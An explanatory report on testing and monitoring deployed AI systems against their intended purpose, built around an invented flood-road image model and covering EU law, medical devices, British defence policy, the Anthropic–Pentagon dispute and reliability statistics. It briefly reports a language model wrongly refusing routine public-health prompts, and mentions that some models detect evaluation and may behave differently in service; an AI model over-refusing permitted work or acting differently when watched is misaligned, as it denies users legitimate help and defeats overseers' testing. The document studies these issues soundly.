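# Testing and monitoring deployed AI systems against their intended purpose, in civilian and military use

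## Why AI systems are tested against a purpose, and tested again after release

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means running it and comparing what it does with what its users need. Hospitals, carmakers, armed forces and AI developers do this before they put a system into service. Many now keep measuring its performance after release, because the system and the world around it may change. Both kinds of assessment require a statement of what the system is for, because an accuracy of 95% may be excellent for sorting holiday pictures but much too low for steering a truck.

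### An invented example: roads under floodwater

Suppose a company sells an image model for use after floods. The model finds the roads in drone photographs and marks each stretch as open or blocked by water. A planner then uses the marked map to route a convoy. The company's two customers are a civilian relief agency that sends out food trucks and a unit of army engineers that moves heavy vehicles.

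The example is invented, but people have built similar systems. *Automatic detection of passable roads after floods* (Ahmad, Pogorelov and colleagues, 2019) describes image classifiers trained to separate passable from impassable roads in satellite pictures. *Continuous Monitoring for Road Flooding With Satellite Onboard Computing For Navigation* (Vatsal, Nandi and Manilal, 2024) describes a design for a flood detector that is small enough to run on board a satellite and is based on floods in one city, Bengaluru in India.

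The *intended purpose* of a system is the use it is for, including its users, setting and conditions. Regulators have their own legal definitions. The relief agency might write "to help a trained planner choose roads for supply trucks in the first two weeks after a river flood". The engineers might write something similar, but specify 40-tonne vehicles, night driving and an enemy with reason to mislead the software. The two groups would also mean different things by "blocked". *Improving Community Resiliency and Emergency Response With Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a routing tool that treated a road as closed if the software found any water on it. That rule is sensible for the tool's purpose, which was to help families drive to a hotel or shelter, but it would rule out many roads that an army truck able to ford half a metre of water could use.

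The *operational design domain* is narrower: it is the set of stated conditions, such as place, weather, inputs and users, in which the system should work. For the agency this could mean daylight photographs less than six hours old, thin cloud at most, and paved roads on flat land. The developer promises nothing about how the system performs outside those limits, and a good test result from inside them is not evidence that it will work elsewhere.

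Once both statements are written down, a tester can run two checks. *Verification* checks that the system meets its written requirements, for example that it finds at least 95% of the blocked stretches in photographs that the developer kept out of training, and returns a map within two minutes. *Validation* checks that it serves its intended purpose in its real setting, which here means that planners using it get trucks to villages. A model can pass verification and fail validation if it finds 95% of the blocked stretches but misses the one flooded bridge that every route crosses.

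Defence organisations usually call the whole activity *TEVV*, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Armed forces also use an older division, between developmental and operational testing, which roughly matches verification and validation. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, explains that developmental testing verifies technical specifications, while operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in realistic conditions. Traditionally an aircraft passed the first, then the second, and then entered service with military units, a step called *fielding*. The study concluded that this clear split had worked for most air force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI and software.

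Suppose the road model passes and both customers start using it. *Continuous testing* means running controlled tests again, on a schedule or whenever the model, data or use changes. The agency might keep 2,000 photographs with known answers and run the model on them every month. *Post-deployment monitoring* means measuring the system, its inputs and its effects during real use, such as how many photographs arrive too dark to read, how often planners overrule the map, and how many trucks turn back. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any kind of measurement after deployment. It counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a pilot in one district would qualify. Keeping monitoring separate from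 continuous testing is useful because the monthly test will catch a change in the model but cannot show that the floods look different this year, since its photographs stay the same.

That second problem is called *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can alter performance. If new silt turns the floodwater from grey to brown, the inputs have drifted. If the agency buys taller trucks, the photographs look the same, but the relation has drifted because some stretches that used to count as blocked now count as open.

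Drift need not do any harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the difference exact. Write f for the model, x for a photograph and y for the true state of the road. At the time of the original test, pairs (x, y) come from a probability distribution P₀, and at a later time t they come from Pₜ. The risk is the average loss, meaning the average cost of the model's errors:

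Rₜ = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Pₜ

A shift is harmful when Rₜ rises too far above the original risk R₀. Someone has to decide how much each kind of error counts and how large a rise is too large, and both decisions depend on the purpose. Suppose the model at first wrongly marks 2 stretches in every 100 as blocked and 1 as open, and a season later wrongly marks 8 as blocked and still 1 as open. For the agency, a needless detour counts as 1 unit of loss and a stranded truck as 20, so its loss per 100 stretches rises from 22 to 28. For the engineers, a stranded truck also counts as 20, but a detour counts as 10 because it crosses exposed ground, so their loss rises from 40 to 100. The same drift therefore gives the engineers far more reason than the agency to stop using the model.

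### How a passed test goes out of date

The National Academies committee called it "a certainty" that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) measured how this can affect accuracy on aerial images in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three standard image models on one collection of aerial photographs, then tested them on pictures held back from that collection and on pictures from two others, using only the kinds of scene that the collections shared. The smallest model correctly classified 98.21% of the held-back pictures but 84.37% of those from one of the unfamiliar collections. The best of the three fell from 98.84% to 91.47%. The collections differ in several ways, including geography and how the images were acquired, so the experiment does not show which difference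 caused the drop.

Developers usually split one batch of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, which can hide such losses. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, using models that locate a smartphone in two disused German mines from small distortions in the earth's magnetic field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on a phone that was not in the training data, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person carrying the phone. Much of this was due to leakage. The recordings consist of overlapping windows, so a random split puts nearly identical pieces of the same walk in both the training and test data, and the test partly measures memorization.

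The team returned to one mine 34 months after the first recordings, with a phone that had not existed then and a person absent from the training data, and ran the old models unchanged. On the locations that were still accessible, about 95% of 299 repeated training runs reached a precision (roughly, the share of location guesses that were right) of at least 0.39, which is 16.5 times chance. The models had kept some of their skill, but nobody could have predicted that figure from the original random split.

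Slow drift in data is harder to notice than a sudden change such as a new phone. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying shifts in data, gives the examples of an ageing population and changing medical guidelines. Performance declines gradually, and the decline may go unnoticed until somebody revises the model.

A second reason to test again is that the software itself can change, even if the conditions around it stay the same. If the relief agency rents the road model as an online service, the vendor can replace it overnight, and the agency's test report then describes software it no longer runs. At three workshops NIST held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, participants described the difficulty of keeping up with "rapid releases from vendors" and of checking new features against policy before switching them on.

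Users also put systems to new uses. A planner who likes the flood map may start using it to choose sites for a camp, although nobody tested whether "open road" implies "dry ground". The US military's Maven has expanded in this way on a large scale. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that the Defense Department established Maven in 2017 and that it detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. By September 2026 the Maven Smart System, the platform that now carries the name, also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), an article about the Pentagon's AI chief. It had also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems, by the chief's count in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Tests of how well Maven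 finds vehicles in video are not evidence of how well it works for budgeting.

A language model can also give different replies to the same prompt (the request that a user types), because it usually composes a reply by drawing each next piece of text at random from a set of likely ones. An ordinary image classifier generally gives the same answer each time it processes the same photograph. If the agency adds a chat assistant that reads the flood map and proposes a route, the assistant may send the convoy over the hill road on one run and along the river on the next. A single good answer before release is therefore weak evidence that later answers will be good.

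### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

The road model has one kind of input and two possible outputs. It can call a blocked road open or an open road blocked, and a tester can count both mistakes. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, can do many tasks and was not built for any single one. The user supplies the purpose and may change it with each prompt. The model has no single operational design domain from which to draw test cases, so the developer's tests before release cover only the tasks the developer thought of.

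Scores on law exams or coding problems are of little help in evaluating the chat assistant. The agency has to test the whole arrangement (model, map, instructions and planner) against its own purpose, and start again when it wants the assistant to do something else. This is expensive, and tools do not carry over well between uses. Rao and colleagues list the need for use-specific monitoring as a separate barrier, and one participant in their workshops complained that people could not build shared monitoring tools because metrics differed across uses.

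Testing is also difficult because the developer and the customer each lack some of the knowledge it requires. The developer knows the model but, according to earlier research cited by Rao and colleagues, does not know how customers use it unless the customers monitor that use and share the information. The customer knows the purpose but often cannot inspect the training data or the model's components. In addition, some models, unlike a road classifier, have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in service.

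Broad training may sometimes help a model cope with unfamiliar inputs, but Almansour and Tonguz cite recent benchmark results suggesting that even large models trained specifically on earth observation data may handle some kinds of distribution shift better than others.

The US military already uses both kinds of system at scale. Officials from the Chief Digital and AI Office told GAO that the Defense Department had counted 378 AI use cases, or specific scenarios in which somebody uses AI, by February 2026. That office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The department's portal for commercial chatbots, GenAI.mil, is open to 3 million military and civilian workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,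 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who put actual users at 1.7 million, while *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. Staff have also built 100,000 agents on the portal, which are programs that carry out tasks for them. If those agents do many different jobs, a list of 378 use cases can hardly describe them all. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and officials credit it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These counts of users and strikes come from officials who favour the technology, and they don't include error rates.

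### Kinds of evidence

Testers, regulators and commanders use several kinds of evidence, each to answer a different question. In the flood example, the questions might be the following.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Statistical reasoning | How often might the model miss a blocked road, given its record so far? |
| Safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting | Why should the agency accept the risk that remains for its drivers? |
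| Controlled test | Does the model still find the blocked roads in photographs with known answers? |
| Red-teaming: deliberate attempts by testers to make a system fail or cause harm | Can an enemy make a flooded road look open? |
| Field trial | Do real planners get real trucks through? |
| Live monitoring | How is the model doing this week, in this flood? |
| Audit | Does the agency carry out the checks it promised? |
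| Failure investigation | Why did this convoy end up in the river? |

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) grades methods for checking AI systems and gives continuous monitoring its highest mark for external validity, meaning how well a method shows a system's behaviour outside the laboratory. The mark seems deserved, but monitoring cannot replace earlier checks because it starts only once people are already relying on the system. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats monitoring as a complement to testing before release. It assigns developers to track drift and the system's stability, and the organisations that adopt a professional tool to check that it is safe in the clinical workflow.

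Monitoring also needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and these often come late or never. In an example from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a bank learns that a loan has failed months after granting it. Practitioners therefore watch for changes in the inputs instead, although such measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance. The problem is worse for the flood planner. A truck driver who finds water on a road marked "open" reports the mistake within the hour, but no one drives down a road marked as blocked, so nobody finds out if it was dry. To learn how often this happens, an agency has to send someone to check a sample of the roads it is avoiding.

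## How an intended purpose is written down

The relief agency wrote that the system's purpose was "to help a trained planner choose roads for supply trucks in the first two weeks after a river flood". A tester cannot work from this sentence alone because it lacks a definition of a blocked road and a limit on wrong answers. Before testing can begin, the agency has to specify the task, the users, the conditions, the excluded uses, the errors it will tolerate, the passing score, and the event that will lead it to withdraw the system.

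### From a sentence to a test

A written purpose starts with the task. Suppose the model labels each 500-metre stretch of road as open or blocked, and "blocked" means water more than 30 centimetres deep somewhere on the stretch, because that stops the agency's trucks. A photograph rarely shows depth, so the tester needs correct labels from people who measured the water on site.

The users are planners who have taken a two-day course and can telephone local drivers, so a trial in which the vendor's engineers read the map would prove little. The conditions of use are those in the operational design domain described earlier. The agency lists three excluded uses: routing ambulances, choosing camp sites and judging whether a bridge will carry a load.

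Tolerable errors take some arithmetic. The agency counted a needless detour as 1 unit of loss and a stranded truck as 20. Suppose the model gives each stretch a probability q of being blocked. Marking the stretch open then costs 20q on average, and marking it blocked costs 1 × (1 − q). The agency should mark it blocked whenever

20q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/21, or about 5%.

For the army engineers, a detour counts as a loss of 10, so their rule is 20q > 10(1 − q), or q > 1/3. If a stretch of road has a 20% chance of being under water, the same software should show it as blocked to the agency and open to the engineers. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about a fifth of the stretches scored at 20% are blocked.

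Next comes the pass mark. The earlier example of a requirement was that the model find 95% of blocked stretches. Take 100 stretches, of which 20 are blocked. At 95% the model misses one of the 20. If it also wrongly blocks 2 of the 80 open ones, it marks 79 stretches as open, and one of those is under water. A convoy whose route has 20 stretches, all marked open, then meets deep water with probability

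1 − (1 − 1/79)²⁰ ≈ 0.22.

That is more than one convoy in five. If the agency can accept one in 20, the model would need to find about 99% of blocked stretches, by the same calculation. The engineers drive shorter routes of 8 stretches, so for them it would need to find about 97.5%. These figures assume that the model's mistakes are independent. If mistakes cluster, for example because one bad photograph affects a whole valley, fewer convoys will meet water, but some of those will meet it several times.

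Finally, the agency needs a rule for when to stop using the map. After every ten convoys, a coordinator counts those that met deep water on a road marked open. If there are three or more, the planners go back to telephoning drivers until somebody has reviewed the map. A model that only just met the one-in-20 target would trigger this rule by chance in about one batch of ten convoys out of 90, while the model with the 95% score would trigger it in about two batches out of five.

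| Part of the specification | Relief agency | Army engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark 500-metre stretches as open or blocked (water over 30 cm) | The same, but blocked means water over 50 cm |
| Users | Trained planners with a telephone | Route officers, often without contact |
| Conditions | Daylight, recent photographs, paved flat roads | Day and night, and an enemy who may disguise roads |
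| Excluded uses | Ambulances, camp sites, bridge loads | Bridge loads, choosing targets |
| Tolerable errors | Stranded truck 20, detour 1 | Stranded vehicle 20, detour 10 |
| Pass mark | Finds 99% of blocked stretches and wrongly blocks at most 5% of open ones | Finds 97.5% and wrongly blocks at most 2.5%, by day and by night |
| Out of use when | 3 of 10 convoys meet deep water, or the vendor changes the model without a new test | The same, or any sign that the enemy is misleading the model |

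The agency could, and probably should, write all of this before a vendor shows it anything, because a buyer who has already seen the scores will be tempted to set the pass mark just below them.

### The provider's statement in European law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 makes the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, responsible for stating the system's purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" (quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*). Regulators determine this use from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A brochure promising "safe roads for any vehicle" would therefore widen the flood model's purpose, even if its engineers intended a narrower one.

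The Act pairs this with *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The planner who picks a camp site from the flood map is an example. A provider cannot deal with such a case just by listing it as excluded. If the system is "high-risk", the legal category that covers uses such as screening job applicants, the provider must assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use.

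Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The data may come from the organisations using the system, so a provider whose customers send nothing back will have little to analyse. The Act sets no general accuracy figure. Instead, the system is judged against the accuracy levels that the provider declares in the instructions for use, and lower levels are easier to meet.

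The Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on how a system is used, whoever supplies it. The engineers' copy of the flood model would fall outside the Act, but the relief agency's copy would not be exempt. If the engineers lent their copy to a civilian agency during a flood, the Act would apply to that use.

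The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so the monitoring duty is postponed too.

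The definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose system, because its provider may not have any particular use in mind. Dessislava Savova, a lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters, thought such a provider could argue that failing to prevent a high-risk use is different from designing a system for it. Regulators could answer that if the provider's acceptable-use policy permits the use, the provider intended it.

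The European Commission's 2026 guidance on high-risk classification takes the stricter view. If a system's documents present it as "broadly applicable" to many kinds of task and setting and do not "consistently" rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats its intended purpose as including those uses, according to the passage reproduced in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026). These documents include contracts, terms of service, usage policies and advertising. A provider that forbids CV screening in its terms but advertises it on its website would presumably not have ruled it out consistently. Smith published the passage in May 2026, and it is unclear whether the wording is final. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, which have final authority over what the Act means.

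### Intended use in medicine

Medical regulators have worked with such statements for much longer. European device law uses the same term, intended purpose, and takes it from the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. American law uses *intended use*, which roughly means what the device is for. Regulators separate this from the *indications for use*, which name the condition and the patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can look beyond the label and infer the intended use from advertising, what sales staff tell doctors, or the design of the device. A doctor may use a device for something else, but the manufacturer may not promote it for that.

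A statement of intended purpose can be very narrow, as it was for IDx-DR, software the FDA authorised in 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The indication covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it specified one model of camera. The FDA said clinics should not use the software on some patients, including pregnant women and people who had had laser treatment on the eye. Depending on the result, the clinic was to refer the patient to an eye specialist or screen them again in twelve months.

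The pass marks for the company's trial, which enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics and which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, were set before the results were known. The software had to correctly identify more than 85% of patients who had the disease and more than 82.5% of those who did not. It reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The 87.2% is well below the flood model's 99% and means the software missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. That is acceptable for this purpose because these patients were due to be screened again within a year, and many people with diabetes skip the specialist examination altogether. It would not be acceptable for patients who already have blurred vision, and the FDA also told clinics not to screen them with the software.

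A statement this narrow makes changes easy to recognise. A clinic that uses a new camera or tests younger patients is outside the indication, and the trial no longer covers its use of the device. A manufacturer that wants to change the device usually needs new evidence, and often a new decision from the regulator, unless the change falls under a plan they agreed in advance.

### The British defence directive

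Armed forces cannot rely on the AI Act, so they write their own rules. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive it has since described as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Unlike European law, which starts from the provider's intention, JSP 936 starts from the operational design domain. Staff must define the operating context, tell operators and the people who own the risk about it, and limit the system's behaviour by place, time or function to estimate the risk better.

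Several duties follow from that definition. Testers must show that the system works across the whole domain, including its edges, and that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. Performance targets must fit the operating context, and the confidence behind them must match the harm a failure would do. Once the system is in use, staff must separately monitor whether the surroundings are still inside the domain and whether performance is still acceptable. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The flood specification has the same parts, but here each project fills in its own numbers.

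Where AI replaces an older method, the UK Ministry of Defence allows a project to base its pass mark on how well that method performed. If people used to plan vehicle routes, software that plans them should fail no more often than they did. This is a sensible shortcut when someone has measured how often the people failed. The relief agency would first have to find out how often its planners sent trucks into water before they had a map.

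The directive uses the term "military delta" for the differences between the military domain and the possibly benign one a civilian product was designed for. If the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, staff must identify these differences and test the AI to understand any drop in performance. They should pay particular attention to malign action by an adversary. For the flood model, the delta would be night driving, heavier vehicles, and an enemy who might lay a grey tarpaulin over a dry road. The vendor's civilian test results are still useful to the engineers as a baseline for measuring any drop.

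In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement from the whole system to the software to the code that implements it, and back again. The ministry acknowledges in its directive that in machine learning this trace is "often lost" at the lowest level. The flood company, for example, supplied thousands of labelled photographs, and the training process adjusted millions of numbers until the labels came out mostly right, so no line of code deals specifically with water 30 centimetres deep. As a result, the ministry says, "it is difficult to ensure" that the software meets the requirements passed down to it.

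As a substitute, developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement, and they must specify the mix of data for training and testing. If trucks will drive at night, the data requirement must include a realistic proportion of night photographs. This helps, but it controls only what goes into the model, not what the model learns. A model trained on many photographs of flooded roads can still rely on the wrong clue, such as the absence of cars. The ministry therefore relies mainly on testing and evaluation. It also requires staff to reject AI where the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

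The directive separates what projects "must" do from what they "should" do, and some important points fall under "should", such as clearly stating the performance requirements for the AI. It also lets projects tailor the rules when they cannot comply, provided they assess the extra risk. Separate defence standards cover the safety of software and of whole systems.

### A contract as a statement of purpose

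The technical documents for a rented general-purpose model may not state an intended purpose, but the contract can at least specify which uses are excluded. In 2026 a dispute over two such exclusions went to court. Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, had a usage policy barring "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version for defence customers was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

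In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted to replace every usage restriction with permission "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to all Pentagon AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a legal label that Congress created to guard against sabotage and subversion.

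Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the work was beyond what Claude could do reliably, given its training and testing and the gravity of a mistake. That is an ordinary statement about an operational design domain, and a tester could in principle check it. The company had a technical worry about surveillance too, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible and that dropping the limits would betray its founding values, and no test can settle either of those points.

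The Pentagon's main argument concerned authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael added the technical concerns that Anthropic could disable or alter the model mid-operation, or that the model could drift as the company introduced new data. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception to a limit, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Supporting the department, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses of it. Commanders do have reason to care about this, because a tool that might be withdrawn or might refuse a task is less dependable,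 however accurate it is.

The California court rejected the technical grounds. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the model did not change until someone replaced it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new Claude model before they approve it. The inputs to an unchanged model can still drift, but that is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while noting that the department was free to choose another vendor.

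On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different statute, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had adequate grounds to doubt whether the armed forces could depend on Claude, given its built-in limits and the contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting. The industry association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

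Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Only one of the two designations still stands, for now. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael estimated in September that the Pentagon's shift of classified work to other companies' models was about 90% complete.

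Both courts had to decide whether the government could lawfully exclude the company. They did not have to decide how often Claude would make a mistake in an autonomous weapon, and the dispute produced no public figures on this. The Pentagon's preferred clause, "any lawful use", would not help anyone find out, because it limits what users may do without naming a task, users, conditions or tolerable errors. A tester cannot derive a test case from it. The clause moves the job of writing down a purpose from the vendor to the department. It also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, make the same point about the presidential memorandum of June 2026 that strengthened the government's position in such contracts.

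An exclusion built into the software, unlike one written in a contract, can make the model refuse a prompt. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Questions about dangerous germs are routine for the agency, but they might look like misuse if they came from a member of the public. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Wrongful refusals are errors for a tester to count, and a specification for a language model should include a limit on them.

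### Does a general-purpose model have a purpose?

Perhaps none of this applies to a general-purpose model such as Claude. A complete list of its uses would be too long to test, and a short description, such as "assists users with text", would be too vague for any result to count as a failure.

The usual reply is that the purpose belongs to the deployment. The relief agency's chat assistant has a task, known users, stated conditions and errors that have consequences, even though its underlying model could also write poetry. Organisations already work this way to some extent. When the Pentagon and its suppliers tested a new Claude model, they used prompts that imitated real applications and compared its behaviour with baselines and human responses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. JSP 936 covers language models in personnel software, requires a risk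 rating for each use, and excludes common office tools where the result has little consequence.

The reply is sound, but it assumes that somebody has written down the deployment's purpose and that people keep to it. Suppose Microsoft's terms forbid using its Copilot assistant to screen job applicants, and one employee of a customer does it anyway. Under the AI Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The lawyer Barry Scannell, in CEE Legal Matters, calls this a possible "massive time bomb", because the employer might become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it. Lawyers have not settled whether one employee's misuse would be enough to make the employer a provider. Either way, nobody would have tested the system for screening applicants.

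An intended purpose is even harder to write down when staff have open access to a system. An unnamed American official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent, "I'll use it for anything I can." The official had also forbidden staff to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once, so the use there is whatever the staff are working on that day.

Even so, the owner of such a portal can write an intended purpose that testers could use. The text could limit the portal to drafts and summaries that the user checks before anyone relies on them, and exclude decisions about named people and anything that feeds into the choice of a target. Testers could then measure how often summaries leave out something important and how often users notice. The owner would also have to read a sample of real prompts to learn whether people respect the exclusions. Anthropic could not do this on the Pentagon's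 systems, but the Pentagon runs the portal and is much better placed to do it.

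## What statistics can show about a system's failure rate

The relief agency's specification lets the flood model miss at most 1% of blocked stretches. No finite test can prove that the model meets this limit, because a worse model could pass by chance on the photographs used. But the agency can calculate the probability that a bad model would pass, and make the test long enough to keep that probability low.

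### How many tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the model misses a blocked stretch. If the tests are independent, the model finds n blocked stretches in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the tester accepts a chance of at most α that a model with miss rate p gets through without a miss. Then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

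n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

With α = 5% (95% confidence), a limit of 1% gives 298.07, so the model has to find 299 blocked stretches without a miss. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 blocked stretches. For small p, the required number is about 3/p, or 4.6/p at 99% confidence. If one stretch in five is blocked, people would have to measure the water on roughly 1,500 stretches to give the model 299 blocked ones.

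This means that a model missing more than 1% would pass less than one time in 20, not that a model that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough. To calculate that probability, the agency would also have to state how likely it thought a good model was before the test, as Bayesian statistics requires.

Even a good model can fail a test that allows no misses. A model that misses 0.5% of blocked stretches would pass the 299-stretch test only 22% of the time. The agency could allow one miss if it used 473 blocked stretches. To give the 0.5% model an 80% chance of passing, the agency would need about 1,940 blocked stretches and could allow 12 misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers the same planning case, in which the true failure rate is about half the permitted one.

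### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have used such limits for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, each level sets a range for the average probability that it fails when needed. The table takes these ranges from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024). It also lists how long a test must be to show that a system's failure probability is below the upper end of each range, which *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives.

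| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

For functions that run continuously, the limits apply to failures per hour. The strictest limit is one failure per 100 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on a single machine.

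IEC 61508 does not require this evidence for software. It treats software failures as systematic rather than random and recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability figure as well, but they knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so adequately. Targets for software can be modest. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, the target was one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based primary protection system and one in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary system.

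Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want military AI to meet established thresholds of this kind. They argue that AI companies have been deciding how much risk to other people's lives is tolerable, and that democratic institutions should decide this instead. They also reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. The British defence directive, by contrast, lets a project base its required performance on that of the method the AI replaces.

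Their point about who should decide is persuasive. However, the level a system needs depends on how often the hazard arises, how bad it is and what other protection exists, and a table of levels doesn't include these factors. The flood model's 1% miss rate lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. That may be enough if drivers can see the water and turn round, but not if they drive at night. Guidance on applying functional safety to AI is also unfinished. In April, ISO/IEC (2026) still listed the part of its technical specification that contains worked examples as a committee draft.

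### What the formula assumes

The test cases have to come from the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in the test must be identical to the future mix, not just similar. Their example is critical software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating record contains no such cases, so a customer whose inputs occasionally include that combination will see failures that don't appear in the record, even if the inputs match it in every other way.

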